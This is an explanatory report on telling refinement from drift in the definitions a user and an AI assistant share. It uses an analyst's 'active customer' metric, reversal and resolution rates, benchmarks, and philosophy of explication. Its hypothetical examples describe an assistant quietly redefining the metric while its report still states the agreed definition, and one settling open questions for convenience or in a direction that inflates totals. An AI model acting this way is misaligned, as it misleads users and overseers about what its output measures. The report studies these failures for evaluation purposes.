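# Telling Refinement from Drift in the Shared Definitions of Long Human-AI Collaborations

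## What users and assistants agree on, and how the agreement can change

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to write replies. Some people work with one assistant for days or weeks on the same project, such as a market analysis, a policy draft or a piece of software. Over that time, the user and the assistant settle what key terms mean, what the work is for and what is off limits. A commitment is a definition, requirement or exclusion that the user has stated or accepted and has not withdrawn. The assistant's task framing is its current understanding of what it should produce, for what purpose and within what limits.

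Suppose an analyst at an online shop asks an assistant for a weekly report on "active customers", which she defines as anyone who bought something in the last 90 days. By the fifth report, the phrase covers a different group of people. She may have made the definition more exact or changed her mind, or the reports may now use a meaning she never chose and hasn't noticed. The heading and chart look the same in every case. An evaluator, meaning anyone who checks the collaboration while it runs or afterwards, has to find out which of these happened.

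### Where the agreement is kept

Two human colleagues would each remember the 90-day rule, but a language model works from the text in its context window. *Context windows*, documentation from Claude's maker, Anthropic, defines the term as everything the model can consult while it writes a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic likens the window to working memory and contrasts it with the training data, the far larger body of text from which the model learned. Its models' windows hold up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

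The window usually starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, a programming tool, that they never see this text. Any notes from earlier sessions come next, followed by the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. A product's "memory" is more text of the same kind. Claude Code keeps a file of notes from past sessions and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first, into each new session. If the analyst's definition is on line 201, the new session starts without it.

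A conversation does not change the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on long exchanges with language models, describes the model's behaviour at each turn as a probability distribution over possible replies, $\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$. Here $r_t$ is the reply at turn $t$, $h_t$ is the history up to that point, $z_t$ is any extra material, such as retrieved documents or saved notes, and $\theta$ is the parameters. Talking to the model changes $h$ and $z$ but not $\theta$. The interface through which other programs call Claude also keeps no record between requests by default, so developers send the full conversation every time.

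On turn 200, then, the agreement on 90 days is available to the model only as a sentence in the transcript. The model has to find that sentence, treat the agreement as still binding and apply it again to new data.

The sentence may no longer be in the context window, because some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first and other software replaces early turns with a summary (compaction). It may also be present but have little effect. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills (context rot). Other text may also compete with the sentence. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Users Change Their Minds* that an outdated requirement may already have shaped plans and intermediate conclusions, which stay in the history and keep influencing the answer after the user withdraws the requirement.

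### What the assistant states and what it applies

Because the model has to apply the agreement afresh each time, the stated definition of a term can differ from its working definition. The stated definition is the wording in the conversation or at the top of the report. The working definition is the meaning the assistant actually applies in its outputs at a given point. If the analyst asks in week five what "active customer" means, the assistant may correctly answer that it means a purchase in the last 90 days, while the database query behind that week's report selects everyone who opened the website. Her question wouldn't reveal the mismatch, but reading the query or checking a few names on the list would.

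Zhang and colleagues took tasks with automatic graders, such as programming and maths problems, and turned each one into a dialogue in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements before asking for the answer. On 125 tasks, the model scored 0.778 on average when it got the whole final task in one message, and 0.367 when it had to work the task out from the dialogue. When the researchers kept the dialogue but also gave the model the exact list of requirements in force at the end, the score rose to 0.549, which closes less than half the gap. The average doesn't show how many of the remaining failures came from outdated requirements and how many from other trouble with a long dialogue. Either way, an accurate statement of the requirements is weak evidence that the output follows them.

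### How two people come to mean the same thing

Psychologists studied a human version of this problem decades before chatbots. They use the term "common ground" for what the partners in a conversation take each other to know and accept. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls the moment-by-moment process of building it "grounding."

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports the classic experiment. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part, with a screen between the partners and the same 12 cards in front of each. The cards showed tangrams, abstract black silhouettes that have no ordinary names. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put the cards in a particular order, and each pair did this six times. In the first round, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking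 two arms out in front". By the sixth, he needed to say only "the ice skater". Across all the pairs, directors went from 41 words per figure to 8, and from 3.7 speaking turns to about one.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shortening as a process of proposal and acceptance. The director presents a description, and the matcher accepts it, questions it or offers another. Once both have accepted it, they can build on it in the next round. The matcher can accept explicitly ("okay", "got it") or simply let the conversation move on. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs caution that moving on doesn't prove understanding, since the listener may have misunderstood without realising it or may be pretending to understand. The listener is also under pressure to let things pass, because objecting takes effort, may offend the speaker and may make the listener look slow.

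When the analyst reads her report and asks for the next chart, she has accepted the report's use of "active" by the ordinary rules of conversation, but she may never have looked at how the assistant computed it. This makes it hard to know what a user agreed to. Endorsement here therefore means the user's informed acceptance of a change, not just her carrying on with the work.

In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark described names like "the ice skater" as conceptual pacts, temporary agreements between particular partners about how to think of a thing that the partners can renegotiate. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a pact with a convention, a more durable meaning that a whole community shares. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) reduces a pact to a statement of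 the form "when I say this, I mean that object".

The analyst's 90-day rule is a pact in this sense, since no dictionary contains it and another shop may well count twelve months. It is also a harder kind of pact than a tangram name. "The ice skater" refers to one card of twelve, and the students discover any mistake as soon as they compare their cards. "Active customer" has to be applied to thousands of people, including many odd cases that nobody has discussed, and there is no final comparison to reveal mistakes.

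### Whether models form such agreements

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran a similar game with pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds. They tested every director-matcher pairing of humans and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Pairs of humans started at 80% accuracy and ended above 90%. When the model directed and a human matched, accuracy started at about 85% and fell by roughly 15 percentage points a round, although the model had the full history of what both sides had written. In games between two copies of the model, the matcher sometimes picked the wrong basket after the director had answered its question properly. At other times the matcher misplaced a basket even though the description was the same one that had worked before.

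Some of the decline may have occurred because the main experiment ran GPT-5.2 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, pairs of models finished the last round at 92 to 100% accuracy, against 77% without it. Zeng and colleagues ran each of those variants at most twice, so the exact figures are unreliable. They see no sign of common ground in the follow-up either, because accuracy did not climb steadily from round to round.

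Wang and colleagues found a different weakness in pairs of GPT-5 agents playing with tangrams. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and used largely the same words as each other. To test whether this overlap depended on their shared history, the researchers spliced together rounds from different pairs and measured it again. The overlap nearly vanished for humans but did not change for the agents, which shared wording in 98% of turns on average with or without a shared history. The agents matched because they had the same training and wrote long, exhaustive descriptions. Nothing in the task rewarded brevity, and no humans played with the agents, so the result is little evidence of how a model treats a definition that a user has spelled out. It does show that an assistant can keep repeating an agreed term for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

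A term like "active customer" is also a worry because, as Zeng and colleagues note, models learn conventional meanings from training data, while a pact exists only in the conversation. In the software business, an "active user" is commonly someone who has logged in. If the model stops applying the 90-day rule, it is likely to fall back on a meaning like that, though neither experiment tested this.

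### Four things that happen to "active customer"

Suppose the analyst's project runs on and her definition meets four events.

In week two she comes across a customer whose only activity all quarter was redeeming a gift card. The original rule doesn't settle whether that counts as buying something. She decides that redemptions don't count and tells the assistant. This is a refinement, because the rule now covers a case it used to leave open, and everyone whose status was already clear keeps that status.

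In week three, her manager wants the figures to reflect more recent activity, so she tells the assistant to use 30 days instead of 90. A customer who last bought something 60 days ago no longer counts as active. The new rule contradicts the old one, but this is a revision because she knowingly replaced the earlier commitment. An assistant would be wrong to resist the change for the sake of consistency.

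In week four, the orders include some from customers who bought a coat, sent it back and got a refund. The analyst has never mentioned such orders. The assistant includes them in its query and doesn't say so in the report. This is a silent assumption, an open case that the assistant settles without telling the user. It breaks no commitment, and the analyst might well have made the same choice, but she hasn't made it. If she had said in week one that refunded orders don't count, the same query would be a violation.

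Then, in week five, the query starts counting logins as purchases. People who haven't bought anything since spring are counted as active because they logged in to check a delivery address. This is drift, because it conflicts with a commitment that is still in force and the analyst has not endorsed it. The line at the top of the report may still read "bought something in the last 30 days". The total goes up, and she may tell her manager that business is improving.

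The number of active customers can change in all four weeks, so the cause can't be identified from the number alone. The events differ in whether cases that were already settled are now decided differently, and whether the user knowingly accepted that. This test is rough and needs more exact criteria.

### Opposite uses of the word "drift"

Researchers use these terms differently, especially "drift". Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift*, study assistants that turn questions into database queries. By "user intent drift" they mean that the user takes back or replaces part of an earlier request. They list the correct query's commitments, such as its filters and the columns it returns, before and after the user's message, and call the two lists $S_{\text{pre}}$ and $S_{\text{post}}$. Drift has occurred when $S_{\text{pre}}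 \nsubseteq S_{\text{post}}$, meaning that at least one old commitment is missing from the new list. By this definition the analyst drifted when she moved from 90 days to 30, but nothing had gone wrong, and this report calls her change a revision.

Zhang and colleagues use the nearly identical phrase "intent drift" for a fault in the model, where parts of the request that the user has replaced still influence the answer. An example would be a report that still uses 90 days after the analyst has switched to 30. *Drift No More?* (2025) applies the word to a model's gradual departure from constraints that never changed. In one example, a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, breaks a word limit as conflicting requests about style accumulate, then returns to the limit after a reminder. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) instead uses the term "evolving" intent, which covers a user who supplies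 a missing detail, changes one or switches to another task. A high rate of drift can therefore mean that a user keeps changing her mind or that a model can't keep to its instructions, and the remedies for these two problems have little in common.

In this report, drift is a change in the assistant's working definition or task framing that conflicts with a commitment still in force and that the user has not endorsed. When a user changes her mind, that is a revision, whatever a given paper calls it. The stale 90-day report is a failure to apply a revision, because the commitment changed and the assistant kept using the old working definition. This gives the analyst the wrong customers, just as drift does, but an evaluator who looks only for changes in the assistant's behaviour will miss it, because that behaviour has not changed.

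## Criteria that separate a sharper definition from a different one

An evaluator can measure the difference between the gift-card decision in week two and the login count in week five by treating a definition as a rule that sorts cases as in, out or undecided. Under the 90-day rule, a customer who bought a kettle last week is in, one whose last order was a year ago is out, and one who only redeemed a gift card is undecided.

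Haslanger (2020), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, similarly takes the content of a concept such as "dog" to be a partition, a division of possible individuals into groups, and allows that division to change over time. The analyst's rule also covers possible customers, including unusual ones the shop has not yet had. Someone who bought 85 days ago is active today but inactive next week, even though the definition has not changed. To compare two definitions fairly, an evaluator has to apply both to the customer records as they stood on a single date.

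### Counting reversed and settled cases

Let $d_1$ be the earlier definition and $d_2$ the later one. Let $D$ be the test cases that $d_1$ decides and $U$ the ones it leaves undecided. Then

$$\text{reversal rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D : d_2(x) \neq d_1(x)\}|}{|D|}$$

$$\text{resolution rate} = \frac{|\{x \in U : d_2(x) \neq \text{undecided}\}|}{|U|}$$

The reversal rate is the share of previously decided cases that now get a different verdict, and the resolution rate is the share of previously undecided cases that now get a verdict. A candidate refinement has a reversal rate of zero and a resolution rate above zero. A case that moves from "in" to "undecided" counts as reversed, since the user has lost an answer.

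In an example with 20 of the analyst's customers, ten bought something in the last 90 days, six of them in the last 30. Six haven't bought anything in more than 90 days. The last four are undecided cases because two only redeemed gift cards, and two bought a coat this month and returned it for a refund. The four events from the analyst's project give these figures.

| Week | What changes | Decided cases reversed | Reversal rate | Undecided cases settled | Resolution rate |
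|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Analyst rules out gift-card redemptions | 0 of 16 | 0% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| 3 | Analyst replaces 90 days with 30 | 4 of 18 | 22% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 4 | Assistant counts refunded orders | 0 of 18 | 0% | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 5 | Assistant counts logins as purchases | 3 of 18 | 17% | 2 of 2 | 100% |

In week five, three customers who should be excluded had logged in during the last 30 days. The two refunded customers appear again in the last row because the analyst still hasn't decided how to treat them.

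The "before" verdicts in this table come from the analyst's commitments, not from the previous week's report. If the assistant goes back to counting purchases in week six, it reverses 3 of 20 verdicts from the week-five report, so the change looks like a new fault. But it reverses none of the verdicts under the analyst's own rules, because the change corrects an earlier fault. Using the analyst's commitments as the baseline also reveals when an assistant has missed the switch to 30 days, since its old query would give different verdicts from the new rule on 4 of 18 decided cases.

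The philosopher Arne Naess had a stricter notion of sharpening, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* summarises. One expression is more precise than another if its admissible interpretations are a non-empty proper subset of the other's. The 90-day rule starts with two open questions, about gift cards and refunds, so it has four admissible readings. The decision in week two eliminates two of them. If all four readings classify a customer the same way, the remaining two do too, so sharpening a definition in Naess's sense can never reverse a decided case.

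A reversal rate of zero on a sample of cases is evidence of refinement, but not proof. If none of the 20 customers had logged in without buying, the login query would have had a reversal rate of zero, even though the assistant had adopted a reading that the analyst never allowed. The strength of the evidence depends on how the evaluator picked the sample.

### The same test for a list of requirements

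Much of what a user and an assistant agree on is a request with many parts rather than the meaning of a single word. TIDE-Bench, an August 2026 benchmark of conversations about databases by Liu and colleagues, compares such requests part by part. A program splits a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, into its separate decisions. Each filter, output column, grouping, sort order and row limit becomes one item in the commitment set $S$. The subset test from the previous section, $S_{\text{pre}} \nsubseteq S_{\text{post}}$, then detects any withdrawn or replaced commitment.

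Suppose the analyst's request contains three commitments: "bought in the last 90 days", "lives in the UK", and "show the total". Excluding gift cards adds a fourth and keeps the first three, so under the test nothing has been withdrawn. Changing 90 to 30 removes "bought in the last 90 days", which counts as a withdrawal.

Liu and colleagues then divide withdrawals into three subtypes:

- A value-level change replaces one value in a filter and leaves its structure alone, as when 90 becomes 30. To spot these, the program also stores each filter with a blank in place of the number.
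- A constraint-level change removes one or more filters and does nothing else. Dropping the UK requirement is an example.
- A projection-level change keeps every filter but alters the output, for instance by asking for names instead of a total.

The benchmark excludes any change that doesn't fit exactly one subtype. This keeps the subtypes separate in the experiment, but a real user may well ask for a new time window and new columns in the same message.

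The program helps detect drift by splitting filters joined by "and" into separate commitments but keeping filters joined by "or" together. If the assistant's query changes from "bought in the last 30 days" to "bought or logged in in the last 30 days", the original filter is no longer a separate item, so the test flags the change. A program that also split on "or" would still find the original filter and pass the query.

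Five annotators checked a sample of the benchmark, and a majority agreed that the user had withdrawn or replaced a commitment in 94.8% of the dialogues built to contain such a change. The check shows that the examples fit the definition, but it didn't include pure additions, so it doesn't show how reliably people can tell additions from withdrawals.

### Changes in what the user wants

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (July 2026), Jihoon Tack, Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville start from the user's intent instead of the query. They describe the intent at each turn with four parts. The function, $f$, is what the user wants done, such as finding a restaurant. Its arguments, $\mathcal{C}$, are details such as the city and cuisine, and $\mathcal{C}^{\text{rev}}$ is the subset the user has revealed so far. The correct answer is $y$.

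The intent state can change in three ways. In a reveal, the function $f$ and $\mathcal{C}$ stay the same and the set of revealed details $\mathcal{C}^{\text{rev}}$ grows. For example, a user asks for a good restaurant in New York and then mentions that she is vegan. In a revision, $f$ and the number of revealed details stay the same, but at least one value changes, such as from New York to Brooklyn. In a function switch, $f$ changes, as when she now wants to book a table, and the details that both tasks share carry over.

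These transitions only partly match the TIDE-Bench subtypes. When Tack, Laban and Neville apply their scheme to SQL, they treat filters as arguments, and output columns, grouping, sorting and row limits as the function. A request for names instead of a total is therefore a function switch, though few people would call it a new task. Dropping the UK filter doesn't fit any of the three transitions, because the number of revealed details goes down and a revision requires it to stay the same. An evaluator who relied on these definitions alone would have no category for dropping a filter, which is one of the most common things users do.

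The definition of a reveal also assumes that the user had the whole intent in mind from the start. The analyst had no view about gift cards until she came across one. Her message would read the same whether she was disclosing an old preference or forming a new one. The case test gives the same result for both, since neither changes a decided case.

Open questions can also depend on one another, which affects the count of undecided cases. To find such pairs, Liu and colleagues ask whether the second question would still arise in the same words if the user had answered the first one differently. In their example, the second question is whether to exclude refunds, which matters only if the user is ranking by money rather than tenure. Similarly, if the analyst decides that placing an order is enough to count as buying, the refund question disappears, because a refunded order was still an order.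 An evaluator has to recount the undecided cases after every such decision.

### Why passing the structural tests is not enough

Suppose the assistant adds a filter that keeps only customers who spent at least £20. All the old commitments are still in the set, so none counts as withdrawn under the subset test. But if three of the ten recent buyers in the original sample spent less than £20, those three move from in to out, and the reversal rate is 3 in 16, or 19%.

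The two tests give different results because the analyst's definition, "anyone who bought something in the last 90 days," both excludes everyone who didn't buy and includes everyone who did. A list of filters states what a customer must satisfy, but it doesn't guarantee that satisfying every filter is enough. This hardly matters in the restaurant example. Someone who asks for a good restaurant in New York hasn't promised to accept every good restaurant there, so adding "I am vegan" contradicts nothing. But when a definition uses "anyone who," an extra filter can contradict what was agreed, so the evaluator should run the case test as well.

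A reversal can also be an improvement. Suppose the analyst told the assistant in week one to include all business accounts, and later found that one of them was the shop's own warehouse ordering stock for display. She is right to remove that account, even though doing so reverses her earlier decision. A rule against all reversals would prevent her from correcting early mistakes like this one.

The opposite problem is a change that scores perfectly but is still bad for the user. In week four, the assistant reversed nothing and settled every open case, so both rates are perfect. But it may have counted refunded orders only because the refund records are in another table and ignoring them made the query shorter. The rates would be the same if it had settled twenty open questions for convenience.

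In a real example from a TIDE-Bench dialogue, the user asks which basketball coaches had disappointing seasons between 2000 and 2010. "Disappointing" means a losing record, but that could be the team's record over the full season or just its record while the coach was in charge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B both used the coach's own record without asking, but the benchmark's correct answer uses the team's full-season record.

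The table of coaches already had every column the models needed for their reading, which also made it the easier choice, though nothing shows that they chose it for that reason. When the user asked for all years instead of 2000 to 2010, both models correctly removed the date filter but still used the wrong record. The user's only correction concerned something else, so the models' unstated assumption went uncorrected.

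### Endorsement and the four outcomes

Neither rate shows who made the decision. In the table of weekly changes, the analyst's switch to 30 days reverses slightly more cases than the assistant's switch to logins, while the analyst's gift-card ruling and the assistant's refund choice both reverse none. The second test is therefore endorsement, which needs separate evidence. Combining the two tests gives four outcomes.

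| | The user has endorsed the change | The user has not endorsed the change |
|---|---|---|
| **It settles open cases and reverses no decided case** | Refinement | Silent assumption |
| **It reverses at least one decided case** | Revision | Drift |

The rows matter even when the user has agreed to everything. After the gift-card ruling, every earlier verdict still stands, but after the switch to 30 days, the analyst can't compare this month's total with last month's until she recalculates last month's. The columns matter because they call for different responses. The assistant should tell the analyst about a refinement before applying it, and if it has already settled a case silently, it should ask her now. In the case of drift, the assistant should go back to the answer she already gave.

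One update can contain several changes, and an evaluator should classify each separately. If the assistant applies the analyst's gift-card ruling and also starts counting refunded orders in the same query, she has approved only the first change, but her approval will seem to cover both if they are classified together.

### Carnap and the conditions for a good replacement

Philosophers have argued about sharpened definitions since at least the middle of the last century, mostly under the heading of explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one that serves some theoretical purpose. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) describes two stages. The theorist first clarifies the old concept informally, with examples of what clearly does and doesn't fall under it, and then gives explicit rules for the new one.

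Carnap set four conditions, all of them matters of degree. The new concept must be similar enough to the old one to replace it in the relevant contexts, and it must be more exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it supports many general statements, such as scientific laws. Finally, Carnap prefers the simpler of two candidates that are otherwise about equally good.

A login-based definition of "active customer" could do well on three of these conditions. Website logs are exact to the second, the query is short, and logins might predict much about how people use the shop. Only similarity counts against it, so whether it qualifies as a refinement depends largely on how strict that condition is.

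Brun discusses a strict requirement, which he associates with a 1968 paper by Hanna, that the new concept apply to everything the old one clearly applied to and to nothing it clearly excluded. That amounts to a reversal rate of zero. Carnap rejected this requirement, and his own favourite example breaks it. For the purposes of biology, the concept "piscis", roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, replaced the everyday concept of a fish. Whales were clearly fish in the everyday sense, but the new concept excludes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives the same reading of Carnap, that an explication may settle open cases and may also change clear ones when that serves its purpose. Many of the best explications are therefore revisions.

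A more recent example is the definition of "planet" that the International Astronomical Union adopted in 2006. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder, 2018) describes how the discovery of Eris, which is more massive than Pluto, had exposed the lack of any accepted definition. Under the new definition, a planet has to orbit the Sun, be nearly round under its own gravity and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. This excluded Eris, which had been a borderline case, but also Pluto, which everyone had called a planet.

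If the test cases are Eris and the nine traditional planets, the resolution rate is 100% and the reversal rate is 1 in 9, or 11%. Adding the Sun and 90 moons, which modern astronomers did not count as planets, lowers the reversal rate to 1%, even though the definition is the same and Pluto is still reclassified. An evaluator should report which cases changed as well as how many, because adding easy cases can make the percentage small.

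Brun also argues that explication replaces a concept and doesn't merely sharpen it. He treats a concept as a term together with the rules for its use, so changing the rules makes a different concept even if the word stays the same. By that standard, the gift-card ruling produces a new concept too, so asking whether the concept is still the same can't separate refinement from revision. The answer is no in both cases.

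His account does explain why keeping one word for two sets of rules causes confusion. Labels such as "active (90 days)" and "active (30 days)" would prevent most of it. Pinder distinguishes full explication, in which the new concept replaces the old one throughout the relevant work, from partial explication, in which a theorist introduces the new concept but keeps using the old one alongside it. A report with a 30-day headline figure above a 90-day chart has only partly replaced the old definition. An evaluator who read only the headline would think the revision was complete.

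### Definitions that change to protect a conclusion

Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) examines what happens to a definition when awkward cases turn up one at a time. It is a dialogue between a teacher and students about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. According to Euler's formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. For a cube, $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$. Then a student produces a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which $16 - 24 + 12 = 4$. Another student defends the formula by declaring that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, and he offers a new definition that excludes it. More counterexamples arrive, and he changes the definition again. Lakatos called this kind of defense monster-barring.

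The student insists that he is only spelling out what "polyhedron" meant all along. Whether he is right depends on the earlier definition. If a polyhedron was any solid whose surface consists of polygons, the hollow cube counted as one, and he has reversed a decided case. If nobody had written a definition down, the case was arguably open and his ruling passes the test. The evaluator can tell the two apart only if someone recorded the verdicts before the awkward case turned up, because a user or an assistant can easily claim afterwards that the new definition is what they always meant.

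Monster-barring can also happen without any reversals. Suppose a report claims that active customers are increasing, and the assistant settles each open question with the answer that raises the total. No single choice breaks a commitment. But if ten unrelated choices all raise the total, chance is a poor explanation, because with even odds on each, that would happen about once in a thousand times. An evaluator should therefore look at the direction of the settled cases as well as their number. The evaluator should count separate choices, not customers, because a single rule about refunds may settle hundreds of customers at once.

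Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks, and to state in the theorem that it holds only where that step works. The analyst could similarly report that purchases fell while logins rose, without changing the definition of "active".

### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson made the best-known objection to Carnap's method in 1963. He argued that the rules for a scientific concept don't help people who are puzzled by an ordinary one. To offer them such rules is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

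Pinder thinks critics too often reduce the objection to these lines, which rest on an argument about purposes. The kinds of concept people use depend on their purposes, and scientists use language for a narrower range of purposes than people do in everyday life. For example, someone may wonder whether an object is really warm if it feels warm to one person and cold to another. A definition of temperature is useful to physicists but doesn't address that question.

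According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many such puzzles arise only because ordinary language is vague. In his view, a problem that disappears when stated more exactly was a confusion to begin with. That may be a fair reply to another philosopher, but it is a poor excuse for an assistant. If the analyst asks how many people buy and gets the number who visit, it doesn't help to tell her that "active" was vague. She may decide that her original question was confused, but the assistant can't decide that for her by answering a different one.

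Brun accepts that a replacement can change the subject, and he thinks people have to judge this case by case. For a botanist, strawberries and blackberries aren't berries, while bananas and aubergines are. That definition suits botany but not a recipe for berry tart. So the evaluator has to know the definition's purpose before deciding which reversed classifications matter. The same change to "active customer" could be harmless in a report about website traffic and serious in a sales forecast.

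Several later philosophers have made purpose central to the answer. In *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018), Michael Prinzing argues that the objection doesn't apply if the original concept persists through the change. For Sally Haslanger and Amie Thomasson, who emphasise function, a revised concept can keep the topic by doing the job the old one did. The analyst uses her figure to track how many people are buying. The 30-day rule still does that job even though it reverses 22% of the decided cases, while the login rule reverses only 17% but no longer does it. The smaller change is therefore worse when judged by purpose, which is a good reason not to rely only on a threshold for the reversal rate.

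Judging a change by purpose has its own weakness, because almost any change preserves a purpose described broadly enough. For example, logins do measure "engagement with the shop". The evaluator should use the purpose the user stated before the change, in her own words.

McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, doubt that any one standard will do. They list several kinds of continuity that people may reasonably care about, and three of them are easy to see in the analyst's office:

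- Disagreements should remain real ones. If the manager still thinks in terms of 90 days, he and the analyst may argue about growth when they are only counting different people.
- The new definition should still let people talk about what mattered in their earlier use of the word. Here that is buying.
- The usual inferences should still work. The analyst reasons from more active customers to more sales, and logins don't support that step.

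Each kind is a matter of degree. On McPherson and Plunkett's proposal, the interests of the people in the conversation determine how much each one counts and how much continuity is enough. Two evaluators working for users with different interests could therefore fairly disagree about whether the same reversed cases had changed the topic. This makes topic continuity hard to score automatically. It is more useful for choosing test cases, because the evaluator can ask which inferences the user draws from the term and include customers for whom those inferences would fail.

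None of this gives the assistant permission to make the change. In *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) asks why people who use a concept should accept one that someone else designed for them. He argues that precision and consistency generally don't give them a reason unless they are already aiming for those things. Otherwise, the designer has to consider what the concept does for its users. An assistant that finds a neater definition of "active customer" is in the designer's position. It can propose the definition and explain the advantages, but the analyst may still prefer a definition that counts people who buy things.

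## When users change their own minds, and which intent counts

To decide whether a report has drifted, an evaluator has to compare it with what the analyst wants. Her message from week one shows what she wanted before the assistant could influence her, but she wrote it before she had thought about gift cards and before her manager asked for more recent figures. If the evaluator held every later report to that message, the 30-day report she asked for would count as a mistake.

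Benchmarks that script a user's changing requests avoid this problem because the script specifies what the user wants at each turn, whereas real users often work out what they want as they go.

### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professional developers of language-model software do this while trying out EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's standards into automatic checks. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had identified up to three well-known people, companies or other entities in each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to write criteria for a good answer, grade some answers as good or bad, and arrive at a set of checks they liked.

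Participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they revised those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had a rule that the entities must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any answer containing one that wasn't. After reading more answers, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes kept a hashtag and sometimes dropped it, writing "Nike" for "#Nike". This participant had to decide whether dropping it was acceptable, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

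Under the four-way table in the previous section, answering the hashtag question is a refinement, because the question was open. Moving from "all" to "most" is a revision, because an answer with two proper nouns out of three used to fail and now passes. Neither is drift as this report uses the word, since the participants made the changes themselves.

The study also shows that a user's first statement of a criterion can be ambiguous. Two participants had a criterion against hashtags in the answers. One meant that the model shouldn't extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, and the other wanted Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so suited only the second. Earlier grades can also mislead. One participant twice marked an answer as bad, despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. An evaluator who read those grades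 later would see a consistent standard that the participant no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues observed nine experienced developers working on one task for under an hour, so their study can't show how common any of this is. They argue that more time wouldn't have settled the criteria, because the participants kept adapting them to the model's behaviour, much as teachers adjust a marking scheme while they mark. That is plausible, but they didn't follow anyone beyond a single session.

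### Discovery or imitation

The two participants who changed "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict for the job, or they may have relaxed it so that the model could meet it.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked for both patterns. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used that sort of help. Each participant read three requests to an AI, such as one for advice on losing weight, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three models' answers to each request and revised or added to their criteria.

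Some of the new criteria were meant to correct problems in the answers. One dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. Other criteria described what the answers already did. A dietitian who had seen well-organised answers added a requirement for a bulleted list of foods. Another read an answer that began by calling the product a poor choice, and then required the verdict to come "right away".

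Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is overfitting, which in machine learning means learning the quirks of particular examples. Their design can't separate the two, because all participants saw the same three answers to each request. Showing bulleted lists to half the participants and plain paragraphs to the rest would come closer to separating them.

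In a single collaboration, an evaluator can ask whether the user's reason would still hold if the output had been different. A dietitian who thinks a diet is harmful has a reason to reject it in any answer. A user who decides that "most will do" because the model can't manage more would lose that reason if a better model came along. Copying a preference from the AI isn't always a fault, though, since someone who first sees a bulleted list in an AI's answer may go on wanting one for good reasons.

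Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write down their criteria before they see any output. This gives the evaluator a baseline that the model hasn't influenced, so they can examine later changes one at a time.

### Stricter users and inconsistent ones

A user can also reject something she once accepted without changing what she means. On the public website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

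In their model, a voter sees two answers of quality $q_a$ and $q_b$ and rejects both when

$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r,$$

where $r$ is the lowest quality the voter will accept. The votes fit a rising $r$, or closer reading that finds more faults in the same answers. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People became harder to please while their preferences between the two answers stayed much the same.

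These votes are about quality, not what a word means, so they apply to the analyst only by analogy. If she rejects a chart in June that she liked in January, she may want a better chart and still mean the same thing by "active". The result is also a reason to ask users to compare two versions instead of judging whether one is acceptable.

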